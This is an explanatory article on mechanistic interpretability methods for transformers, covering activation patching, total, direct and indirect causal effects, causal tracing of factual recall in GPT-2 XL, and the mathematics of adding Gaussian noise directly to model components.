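# Locating components of transformer models by perturbing activations and measuring the change in output

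## Transformer components and causal effects

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many layers of the same few parts. Training sets the rules by which a model answers, without anyone writing them, and they end up spread over millions or billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to determine what the individual parts do.

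A basic way to test whether a component affects a model's answer is to change the component's output while the model processes a prompt, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure how much the answer changes. The new value may be the original plus random (often Gaussian) noise, zero, or the value the same component had when the model processed a different prompt. Using a value from a different prompt is called activation patching. If the answer changes greatly, the component played some role in producing it. Determining what that role was is harder, and requires some terms from transformer architecture and the theory of causation.

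### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, the token's embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position, and researchers call this running state the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. In the notation of a recent survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

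$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the state, so the state at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore replace one term, leave the others unchanged, and let the later layers recompute. Real models also rescale the vectors, but interpretability work often leaves this step out of the equations.

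The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Only heads move information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

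Papers differ in how they use the terms "neuron" and "component". In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a layer's output vector, so two papers about neurons may be about different objects. "Component" is used even more loosely. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph of computations in which the researcher chooses the nodes. A node can be a whole layer or one neuron at one token position. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this work began, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total.

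After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A logit difference of 3 makes one token about 20 times as likely as the other. Either a logit difference or a probability can serve as the output measure, the single number that records the model's behaviour. The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation is the rate at which the measure changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount.

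### Information that is present and information that is used

A neuron that is strongly active whenever a prompt mentions a landmark in Seattle may not help to produce the answer "Seattle". The later layers may be insensitive to the vector the neuron adds, or that vector may affect only some other prediction.

The same caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of what activations contain. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that such results are only correlational, because the information may be there by coincidence and have no bearing on the model's predictions.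 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) repeats this point among its principles and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probing and activation copying on the same network. They trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image in place of words, to count black shapes. The model produces its answer from a special summary position. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that position with over 90% accuracy, but copying in the position's activation from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. For the positions showing the shapes, probes did poorly in the middle layers, where copying changed the answer, and passed 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying had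 no effect. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed where copying has no effect, and that copying can change the answer where a probe does poorly. It used one small model and synthetic images, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

The evidence from one language model is messier. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B (2024) and split it into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. They then removed features from the model's activations and counted how often its True/False answer flipped. Removing features that had large weights in the probe but low gradients for the answer flipped 6% of answers. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27%, depending on how many were removed,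 and removing random features flipped 1%. The comparison favours the second group, because the gradient of the answer was used to select it. The gap also shrank when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, to 12.2% for the second group against 8.5% for the first. The features with large weights in the probe therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

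### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal theory has separate notation for observing a variable and intervening on it. $E[Y \mid Z=2]$ is the average of $Y$ over the cases in which $Z$ happens to be 2. $E[Y \mid do(Z=2)]$ is the average of $Y$ when someone sets $Z$ to 2, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had, and lets the variables downstream change in response.

Take a graph with three nodes. $X$ is the input, with 1 for an intact prompt and 0 for a damaged one. $Z$ is the activation of one component and $Y$ is the output measure. Arrows run from $X$ to $Z$, from $Z$ to $Y$, and from $X$ straight to $Y$; in a transformer this last arrow stands for every route that bypasses the component. Let $Z = 2X$ and $Y = X + 3Z + 2XZ$. An experimenter who can set $X$ and $Z$ separately gets four results:

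| $X$ | $Z$ | $Y$ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | damaged prompt, nothing else changed |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | intact prompt, nothing else changed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | intact prompt, component held at its "damaged" value |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | damaged prompt, component set to its "intact" value |

The total effect of changing $X$ from 0 to 1 is 11. The direct effect, measured by changing $X$ while holding $Z$ at its value under $X=0$, is 1. The indirect effect, measured by keeping $X$ at 0 and setting $Z$ to the value it would have under $X=1$, is 6.

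The direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 6 add up to 7, but the total effect is 11. The missing 4 comes from the product term $2XZ$, which contributes only when both $X$ and $Z$ are non-zero. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on locating behaviours in models, gives "total effect = direct effect + indirect effects" as a general formula, but it generally holds only for linear models. Judea Pearl proved in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes $X$ from 1 back to 0 with $Z$ held at 2, so $Y$ falls from 11 to 6, and $6 - (-5) = 11$.

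The example also shows that observing $Z$ is not enough to determine its causal effect on $Y$. In ordinary runs $Z=2$ always comes with $Y=11$, but setting $Z$ to 2 on a damaged prompt gives only 6. If the rule for the output were instead $Y = 11X$, $Z$ would still predict $Y$ perfectly and a probe on $Z$ would score the same, but $do(Z=2)$ would not change $Y$.

### From drug trials to language models

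These definitions come from the statistics of treatments and their side effects. Robins and Greenland split total effects into direct and indirect parts in 1992, and Pearl later renamed the parts "natural" effects, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. To measure the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug.

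Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The treatment cures the patient, but its direct effect is zero because holding aspirin at its untreated level (none) stops the drug from working. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero.

In medicine such quantities are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. This problem does not arise with a neural network, because a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary and set any activation to any value. Vig and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 when they brought mediation analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. Mueller and colleagues credit that work with popularizing causal methods in interpretability.

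Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of the swap was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken for "man". They ran this on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences with ambiguous pronouns and found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them together.

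They also found that effects were nearly additive. The sum of the effects of single heads was within 0.7 to 11.3% of the effect of intervening on all heads at once, and the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. They called the second result surprising for a non-linear model, and it may not hold elsewhere. Two years later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a different task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found heads in GPT-2 small that perform a function only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally perform it.

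### Restoration and disruption

Experiments on transformers usually start from two runs. In the clean run the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run the researcher damages the input, with noise or by swapping words, so that the model tends to lose the original answer. Restoration copies a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the answer returns. Disruption changes the activation in the clean run to see whether the answer is lost. For disruption with a value from a reference prompt, Kramár and colleagues write the effect of a component $n$ as

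$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{ref}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ the output measure (the label "ref" replaces theirs).

Restoring an activation and disrupting it can change the output by different amounts. In the table above, restoring $Z$ on the damaged prompt raises $Y$ by 6, from 0 to 6, while disrupting $Z$ on the intact prompt lowers $Y$ by 10, from 11 to 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes restoration as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and disruption as a test of whether it is necessary to keep it. Neither result implies the other. For Pearl's patient, aspirin without the drug has no effect, but taking the aspirin away from the treated patient undoes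 the cure.

Papers use the word "noise" inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoration "denoising" and disruption "noising", and many papers do the same, although "noising" often involves no random noise and instead means copying in activations from another well-formed sentence. Kramár and colleagues label that second prompt $x^{\text{noise}}$. Northeastern University uses "noise patching" for replacing activations with either random noise or zeros. The best-known use of actual Gaussian noise is in causal tracing, a restoration method in which the experimenter corrupts the input with noise and then copies clean activations back in. When a paper mentions noise, it helps to check what replaced the activation and in which run.

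### The two test tasks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two small tasks. The first is factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". The subject occupies a few known tokens, so an experimenter can corrupt only those. An experimenter can also swap the subject for another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", so the corrupted run also has a definite answer.

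The second task is indirect object identification, introduced by Wang and colleagues. A typical prompt, as worded by Zhang and Nanda, is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, but the right name received only 49% of the total probability on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is probably lower because the scoring was stricter, requiring the right name to be more probable than every other token and not just the other name.

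This task is useful for testing methods because a detailed answer already exists. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and later researchers check whether a new technique finds the same heads. The list is imperfect, since the proposed circuit failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues set for it.

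## Causal tracing, which adds noise to the input and restores activations one by one

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. They add noise only to the words that name the subject, then restore one clean activation at a time.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenter stores the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, the whole residual-stream vector, at every token position $i$ and layer $l$, and records $P(o)$, the probability of the correct next token $o$ (here, "Seattle").

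In the corrupted run the prompt is the same, but the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of each subject token before the first layer:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(0)} = h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2 I)$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text, and each coordinate gets independent noise. The noise corrupts all later activations that depend on the subject, and the probability of the correct token becomes $P_*(o)$.

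The third run starts with the same noise. At layer $l$, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at position $i$ with its value from the clean run, then lets the later layers recompute from one clean state and many damaged ones. The model now gives the correct token a probability $P_{*,i,l}(o)$. Repeating this run for every position and layer shows where restoring a clean state makes the correct token more likely.

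The programming tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) repeats the procedure on the Space Needle prompt. GPT-2 XL splits the subject into four tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le"). In the clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 97.6%. Adding noise to those four tokens lowers it to 2.6%, just behind "Los" and "San", and the next candidates are Toronto, Chicago and Houston. The noise removes the identity of the landmark but leaves the words "is in downtown" intact, so the model still predicts a city. The prompt has seven tokens and the model has 48 layers, so a full map of the hidden states takes 336 restored runs. Arora's code uses the same noise in all of them. With fresh noise in every run, differences between cells of the map would partly reflect random differences in the noise.

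The noise is large. Arora's value for $3\sigma$ is about 0.135, so $\sigma$ is about 0.045. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, so a typical noise vector has length $0.135 \times \sqrt{1600} \approx 5.4$. A typical embedding is only about 1.8 from the average embedding, so the sum of the two is mostly noise. The original formula is ambiguous about whether $3\sigma$ is a variance or a standard deviation, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) confirms that it is a standard deviation.

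### Total and indirect effects in GPT-2 XL

The total effect of the noise is the probability lost between the clean and the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that returns when the experimenter restores that state alone:

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}_{i,l} = P_{*,i,l}(o) - P_*(o)$$

This is the indirect effect from the three-node graph, with the hidden state as the mediator.

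Meng and colleagues averaged both quantities over 1,000 prompts about facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. To collect the prompts, they took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 records, and had the model continue the text with the most probable token at each step. They kept a text if the model produced the correct object before any other capitalized word, and used everything up to the object as the prompt. They ran each prompt with ten random samples of noise.

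The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The average total effect is therefore about 18.5 percentage points (the paper gives 18.6, which rounding can explain). The Space Needle prompt, at 97.6%, is far from typical.

In the main result, restoring the hidden state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject, such as "le" in "Space Needle", had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points. The probability of the correct token rose from 8.47% to about 17.2%, so restoring this one vector recovered $8.7 / 18.6$, or 47%, of the probability that the noise had removed.

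The paper's supplement gives a different average score for the same state after restoration, 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. It also gives 15.0% for restoring MLP outputs, which agrees with the MLP effect of 6.6 points reported in the main text. Someone may have entered the MLP figure twice, or some numbers may be left over from an older experiment. The first version of the supplement gives the noise level as 0.1 and the published version gives it as $3\sigma$, yet both report the same 8.47% and 15.0%. With the lower figure, the state at layer 15 recovers about 35% of the loss instead of 47%, which is still a large share for one vector.

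A third figure in the supplement, 19.5%, is the average score when the experimenter picks the best layer separately for each prompt. It overstates what restoring any fixed layer would achieve, because choosing the maximum after the fact favours layers that happened to do well.

### The early site and the late site

Strong effects appeared in two places. The first was the last token of the prompt in the final layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last vector at that position, so restoring that vector restores the prediction completely. The second was the last subject token in the early and middle layers, which Meng and colleagues present as a new discovery. The 95% confidence intervals at both sites separated the peaks from the surrounding layers.

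The transformer's design helps explain the early site. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last subject token is the first at which the model can combine the whole name. Restoring that token's activation in the lowest layers brings back little more than the last piece of the name. By the middle layers of the clean run, attention heads have gathered the other pieces into the same vector. Restoring the activation in much later layers helps less, because the heads that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt may already have copied it from the corrupted activations.

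### Separating MLP layers from attention

Restoring a whole hidden state does not show which earlier components mattered, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output generally had almost no effect, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They then restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, from four below a chosen layer to five above it. The joint effect of restoring ten layers need not equal the sum of their individual effects.

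| Restored from the clean run | Position | Average gain (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

At the last subject token, the MLP layers had about four times the effect of the attention layers, while attention had a strong effect at the end of the prompt. The last row uses the supplement's score of 16.5% minus the corrupted score of 8.47%. The shares need not add up to 100% because the interventions overlap. For example, a clean hidden state at layer 15 already contains the clean MLP outputs of the layers below it.

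Restoring ten layers together makes the effect large enough to measure but locates it less precisely. A peak "at layer 17" means that restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model, had the largest effect. It does not show that layer 17 matters more than its neighbours.

### Freezing the MLPs

In a second experiment on the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues again restored one hidden state at the last subject token, but fixed all MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could still influence the answer through attention, but it could not change the MLP outputs at that token.

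With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in the higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the low states matter as inputs to the middle-layer MLPs, and that the higher states already contain the results. They proposed that a middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

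Alternatively, the low states might lose their effect because the frozen MLPs keep adding outputs that the model computed for a damaged subject, whether or not the MLPs perform any lookup. A state at layer 5 still has to pass through many more of these MLPs than a state at layer 40.

Follow-up work by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues provides a useful control by freezing either the MLP layers or the attention layers at the last subject token. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, again with ten noise draws. Freezing the MLPs lowered the curve of effects by a large amount, while freezing attention barely changed it. If the drop came only from the damage caused by freezing components, freezing attention should have lowered the curve too, unless attention adds very little at this position. The drop from freezing the MLPs shrank after layer 8, and the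 researchers chose to edit facts in layers 3 to 8, although whether tracing is a good guide for editing is a separate question.

### Checks on the noise

The results could depend on the kind of noise, so Meng and colleagues varied it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of $3\sigma$, the total effect became very small. The corrupted run then differed so little from the clean run that they could hardly measure what any single state restored. The factor of three is therefore a practical choice that makes the noise strong enough to remove the answer.

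Noise drawn uniformly between $-3\sigma$ and $+3\sigma$ was strong enough for tracing, but its effects were smaller than those of the Gaussian noise. Part of the reason is probably that the uniform noise differed in size as well as shape, since its standard deviation is $3\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or about $1.7\sigma$.

They also drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This gave total effects large enough for tracing, though smaller than with $3\sigma$, even though noise with that covariance has about the same overall variance as the noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ that had been too weak. The non-zero mean may account for some of the difference. The direction of the noise may also matter, since matched noise is concentrated along the directions in which real embeddings differ from each other, which later layers presumably respond to.

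In the standard design, the last subject token, where the early site appears, is also the last token with noise added, which might explain its importance. To check this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. They found somewhat smaller effects, which they attributed to the model losing part of the relation between subject and object. The effects still peaked at the last subject token, and the MLP layers there kept their large role.

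All these variants use random noise, and the main alternative is to replace the subject's name with another subject's. Meng and colleagues also compared their maps with maps made using integrated gradients, a gradient score. The integrated gradients maps were scattered and did not reveal the early site.

### Other models and exceptions

Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They set the noise separately for GPT-J (0.025) and GPT-NeoX (0.03) to match the size of the embeddings. In all four models, the MLP layers at the last subject token had large indirect effects, but the effect peaked at different layers.

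In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that this is because these models have fewer layers (28 and 44, against 48) and so must combine the parts of a name within one or two of them. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states at positions before the last subject token lowered the probability of the correct answer on average, so restoring a clean state can make the answer less likely when the activations around it are still corrupted.

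Some prompts do not fit the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the developer of "NTFS", the decisive state is at the last letter, as usual. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", it is at the first word, "Windows". For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it is at "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" has little effect. These exceptions make sense because the first word is enough to identify the company.

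In other cases, the model may have guessed the answer rather than recalled it, which raises more doubt about what the tracing has found. When asked where Madame de Montesson died, the model relied mainly on the word "Madame" and may have guessed a French city from the French title. On a prompt about a musician's instrument, no group of MLP layers at the tokens of the name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing". Selecting prompts that the model answers correctly, as Meng and colleagues did, cannot exclude such guesses.

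### Causal tracing in 2025 and 2026

Causal tracing is still widely used. Zhang and colleagues present it in their 2026 survey as a representative example of patching, and new papers often keep the original settings. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how the presentation of a source influences a model's numerical estimates. The paper adds noise of three standard deviations to the tokens that present an analyst, restores states in each of 64 layers, and averages the results over ten noise draws. An estimate has no single correct token, so the paper measures the average first digit, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.

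In that paper and several others, researchers divide the indirect effect by the total effect:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means it fully recovered the clean result. The ratio makes prompts comparable but becomes unstable when the noise barely changes the output, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* therefore clips extreme values to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

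Other researchers have changed which part of the prompt receives the noise or which component they restore. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a method for updating facts that change over time, extends the procedure to separate the subject's contribution from that of the time expression. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. It adds the usual noise to the subject but restores the combined output of these MLPs at the last token of the prompt, and it measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. It also selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which removes the bias of reporting a maximum on the data used to find it.

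Researchers have disagreed about how to corrupt the input of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of always predicting the next word. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps the Gaussian noise of $3\sigma$ and, when tracing MLP or attention outputs, restores several neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer alone again has little effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the subject with the model's own mask token. Diffusion models process partly masked text throughout training and use, so a masked subject is an ordinary input for them, unlike a noisy embedding.

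Researchers have also applied the method to models that process images. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to the whole image and restoring selected activations, in work on reducing descriptions of objects that are not there. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies the three runs to a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors, and uses the similarity between image and text as the output measure. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studies how such models judge whether a scene is safe, and mainly uses pairs of almost identical images. Adding noise to the image tokens gave a weaker contrast, but when it changed the verdict, it identified layers within two layers of those found with the pairs.

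Images also provide a clear case in which restoration and disruption coincide. Suppose that every position in the model holds either image or text. Copying damaged image states into a clean run then leaves clean text states beside damaged image states, and copying clean text states into a damaged run produces the same mixture. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that disrupting the whole image is therefore the same intervention as restoring the whole text. Restoring a single state, as in ordinary causal tracing, is equivalent to disrupting every other state at once, which is a very different experiment from disrupting only the state under test.

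*KUDA* (2026), a method for making a model forget selected knowledge, uses the three runs to measure how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs contribute to the correct answer. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the best small set of components instead of the best single one, and treats the original method as the special case of a set with one member.

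## Adding Gaussian noise directly to a component

Causal tracing adds noise to the input and then restores one activation. A more direct test leaves the prompt unchanged and adds the noise to the component itself, so it needs no corrupted run or second prompt.

### The procedure

For one component and one prompt, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model and record the output measure. Call it $F(a)$, where $a$ is the component's activation and $F$ stands for everything the model computes from it on this prompt.
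2. Draw a number $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. For a head, whose output is a vector, draw a separate number for each coordinate.
3. Run the model again. When the computation reaches the component, replace $a$ with $a + \epsilon$ and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record the change, $\Delta = F(a+\epsilon) - F(a)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise draws, do the same on other prompts, and average either $\Delta$ or $\Delta^2$.

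Doing this for every component gives a ranking.

Adding noise directly to a component disrupts one activation while the others start out intact. Causal tracing instead restores activations, so the two methods can give different results. In causal tracing, the noise removes only the subject's identity, but noise added to a head disturbs everything the head carries, which may include grammar or formatting unrelated to the fact under study.

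Noise can also be used to rank neurons without adding it to them directly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise to the input embeddings 100 times and score each neuron by how far its activation moves on average. This score measures the neuron's sensitivity to the input rather than its effect on the output. They use the ranking only to pick candidates, and the causal evidence comes from then setting those neurons to zero. In a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, zeroing the top three neurons cut the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France to 0.0005%.

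### What small noise measures

If $F$ is smooth and $s$ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(a+\epsilon) \approx F(a) + F'(a)\,\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(a)\,\epsilon^2$$

Here $F'(a)$ is the gradient, and the second derivative $F''(a)$ is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Over many draws $\epsilon$ averages to zero and $\epsilon^2$ averages to $s^2$, so

$$E[\Delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 F''(a), \qquad E[\Delta^2] \approx s^2 F'(a)^2$$

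The average signed change in output measures only curvature at this order, because positive and negative noise draws push the output in opposite directions and the gradient terms cancel. Squaring the changes before averaging prevents this cancellation, and the gradient then dominates.

On the intact prompt of the earlier three-node example, $Y = 1 + 5Z$, a straight line. Setting $Z$ to its "damaged" value lowers $Y$ from 11 to 1, but adding noise to $Z$ changes $Y$ by an average of exactly zero at every noise level. A researcher who ranked components by the signed average would therefore put $Z$ last. The root mean square change (the square root of the average of $\Delta^2$) is $5s$.

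When $F$ is curved, both quantities are non-zero. Suppose $F(a) = 3a + a^2$ and $a = 1$, where the gradient is 5 and the second derivative is 2. The noise changes the output by $5\epsilon + \epsilon^2$. With $s = 0.5$, the average change is $s^2 = 0.25$, as the formula predicts. The average squared change is $25s^2 + 3s^4 = 6.4375$, since $\epsilon^3$ averages to zero and $\epsilon^4$ to $3s^4$. Its square root is about 2.54, compared with $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ from the gradient alone. The approximation gets worse as the noise grows. At $s = 2$, the gradient gives 10, but the true value is about 12.2.

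An experimenter can separate the two terms by using each draw twice, once with its sign reversed. In this example, half the difference between the two outputs is $5\epsilon$ and half the sum of the two changes is $\epsilon^2$. *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury, 2026) uses such pairs to test which groups of parameters a model's output is most sensitive to.

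For a component that outputs a vector, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$, independent noise on each coordinate gives

$$E[\Delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad E[\Delta^2] \approx s^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates. Upward curvature in one coordinate can cancel downward curvature in another, so the signed average can be zero even when the function is far from linear. If the noise has a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$ instead of being independent with equal variance in each coordinate, the two results become $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ and $g^\top \Sigma\, g$.

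The first of these results also applies outside noise experiments. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, used the same expansion to average a network's output over the input features that an experimenter leaves free. Wiest and colleagues prove the second for random perturbations of $+1$ or $-1$ on each parameter. The same algebra applies to activations, and it shows that the link to the squared gradient requires only independent noise coordinates with mean zero and equal variance, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

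Some researchers report the variance of the output instead of the average squared change. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the whole response, and scores each generated token by the variance of its log-probability over repeated draws. The variance equals the average squared change minus the square of the average change. For small noise, the subtracted term is of order $s^4$, so the variance is also roughly proportional to the squared gradient.

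The formulas also show why the same $s$ does not perturb a head and a neuron equally. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, so its noise vector has a typical length of $8s$, while the noise added to a neuron is a single number of typical size $s$. The resulting change in the residual stream also depends on the output weights.

### Where the gradient is zero

Small-noise formulas fail where a function is flat nearby but changes further away. Many MLP neurons apply a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take $F(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$ at $a = 0$, with $s = 1$. The gradient and the second derivative are both zero, so both formulas predict no effect. But $\epsilon$ exceeds 1 in about 16% of draws, and the output then rises. With $\varphi$ for the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ for the probability of falling below a value, the exact average is

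$$E[\Delta] = \varphi(1) - \big(1 - \Phi(1)\big) \approx 0.242 - 0.159 = 0.083$$

The root mean square is about 0.27. Halving $s$ reduces the average change to 0.004, a twentieth of its previous value, whereas with a smooth curve it would fall to a quarter of that value.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that gradients and small perturbations can falsely assign zero importance in flat regions. Larger noise avoids this, but the ReLU's output is zero on this prompt, so the 0.083 describes what would happen if its input were higher. Whether that counts as an effect of the component depends on whether the researcher wants to know what produced this answer or what could have changed it.

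A neuron is off for some prompts and on for others. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for a ReLU whose input follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The paper's perturbation shrinks the old input slightly while adding noise, so the overall spread stays constant. When the old and new inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the formula implies an average squared change of 0.20 before the ReLU and 0.09 after it, so the ReLU removes a little over half of it.

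Whole models show a similar flatness. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed over long stretches and then changed quickly at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and with model size, and untrained models had none. Hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign on a path that typically crossed only one boundary, so the flat stretches do not come from single ReLU-like switches.

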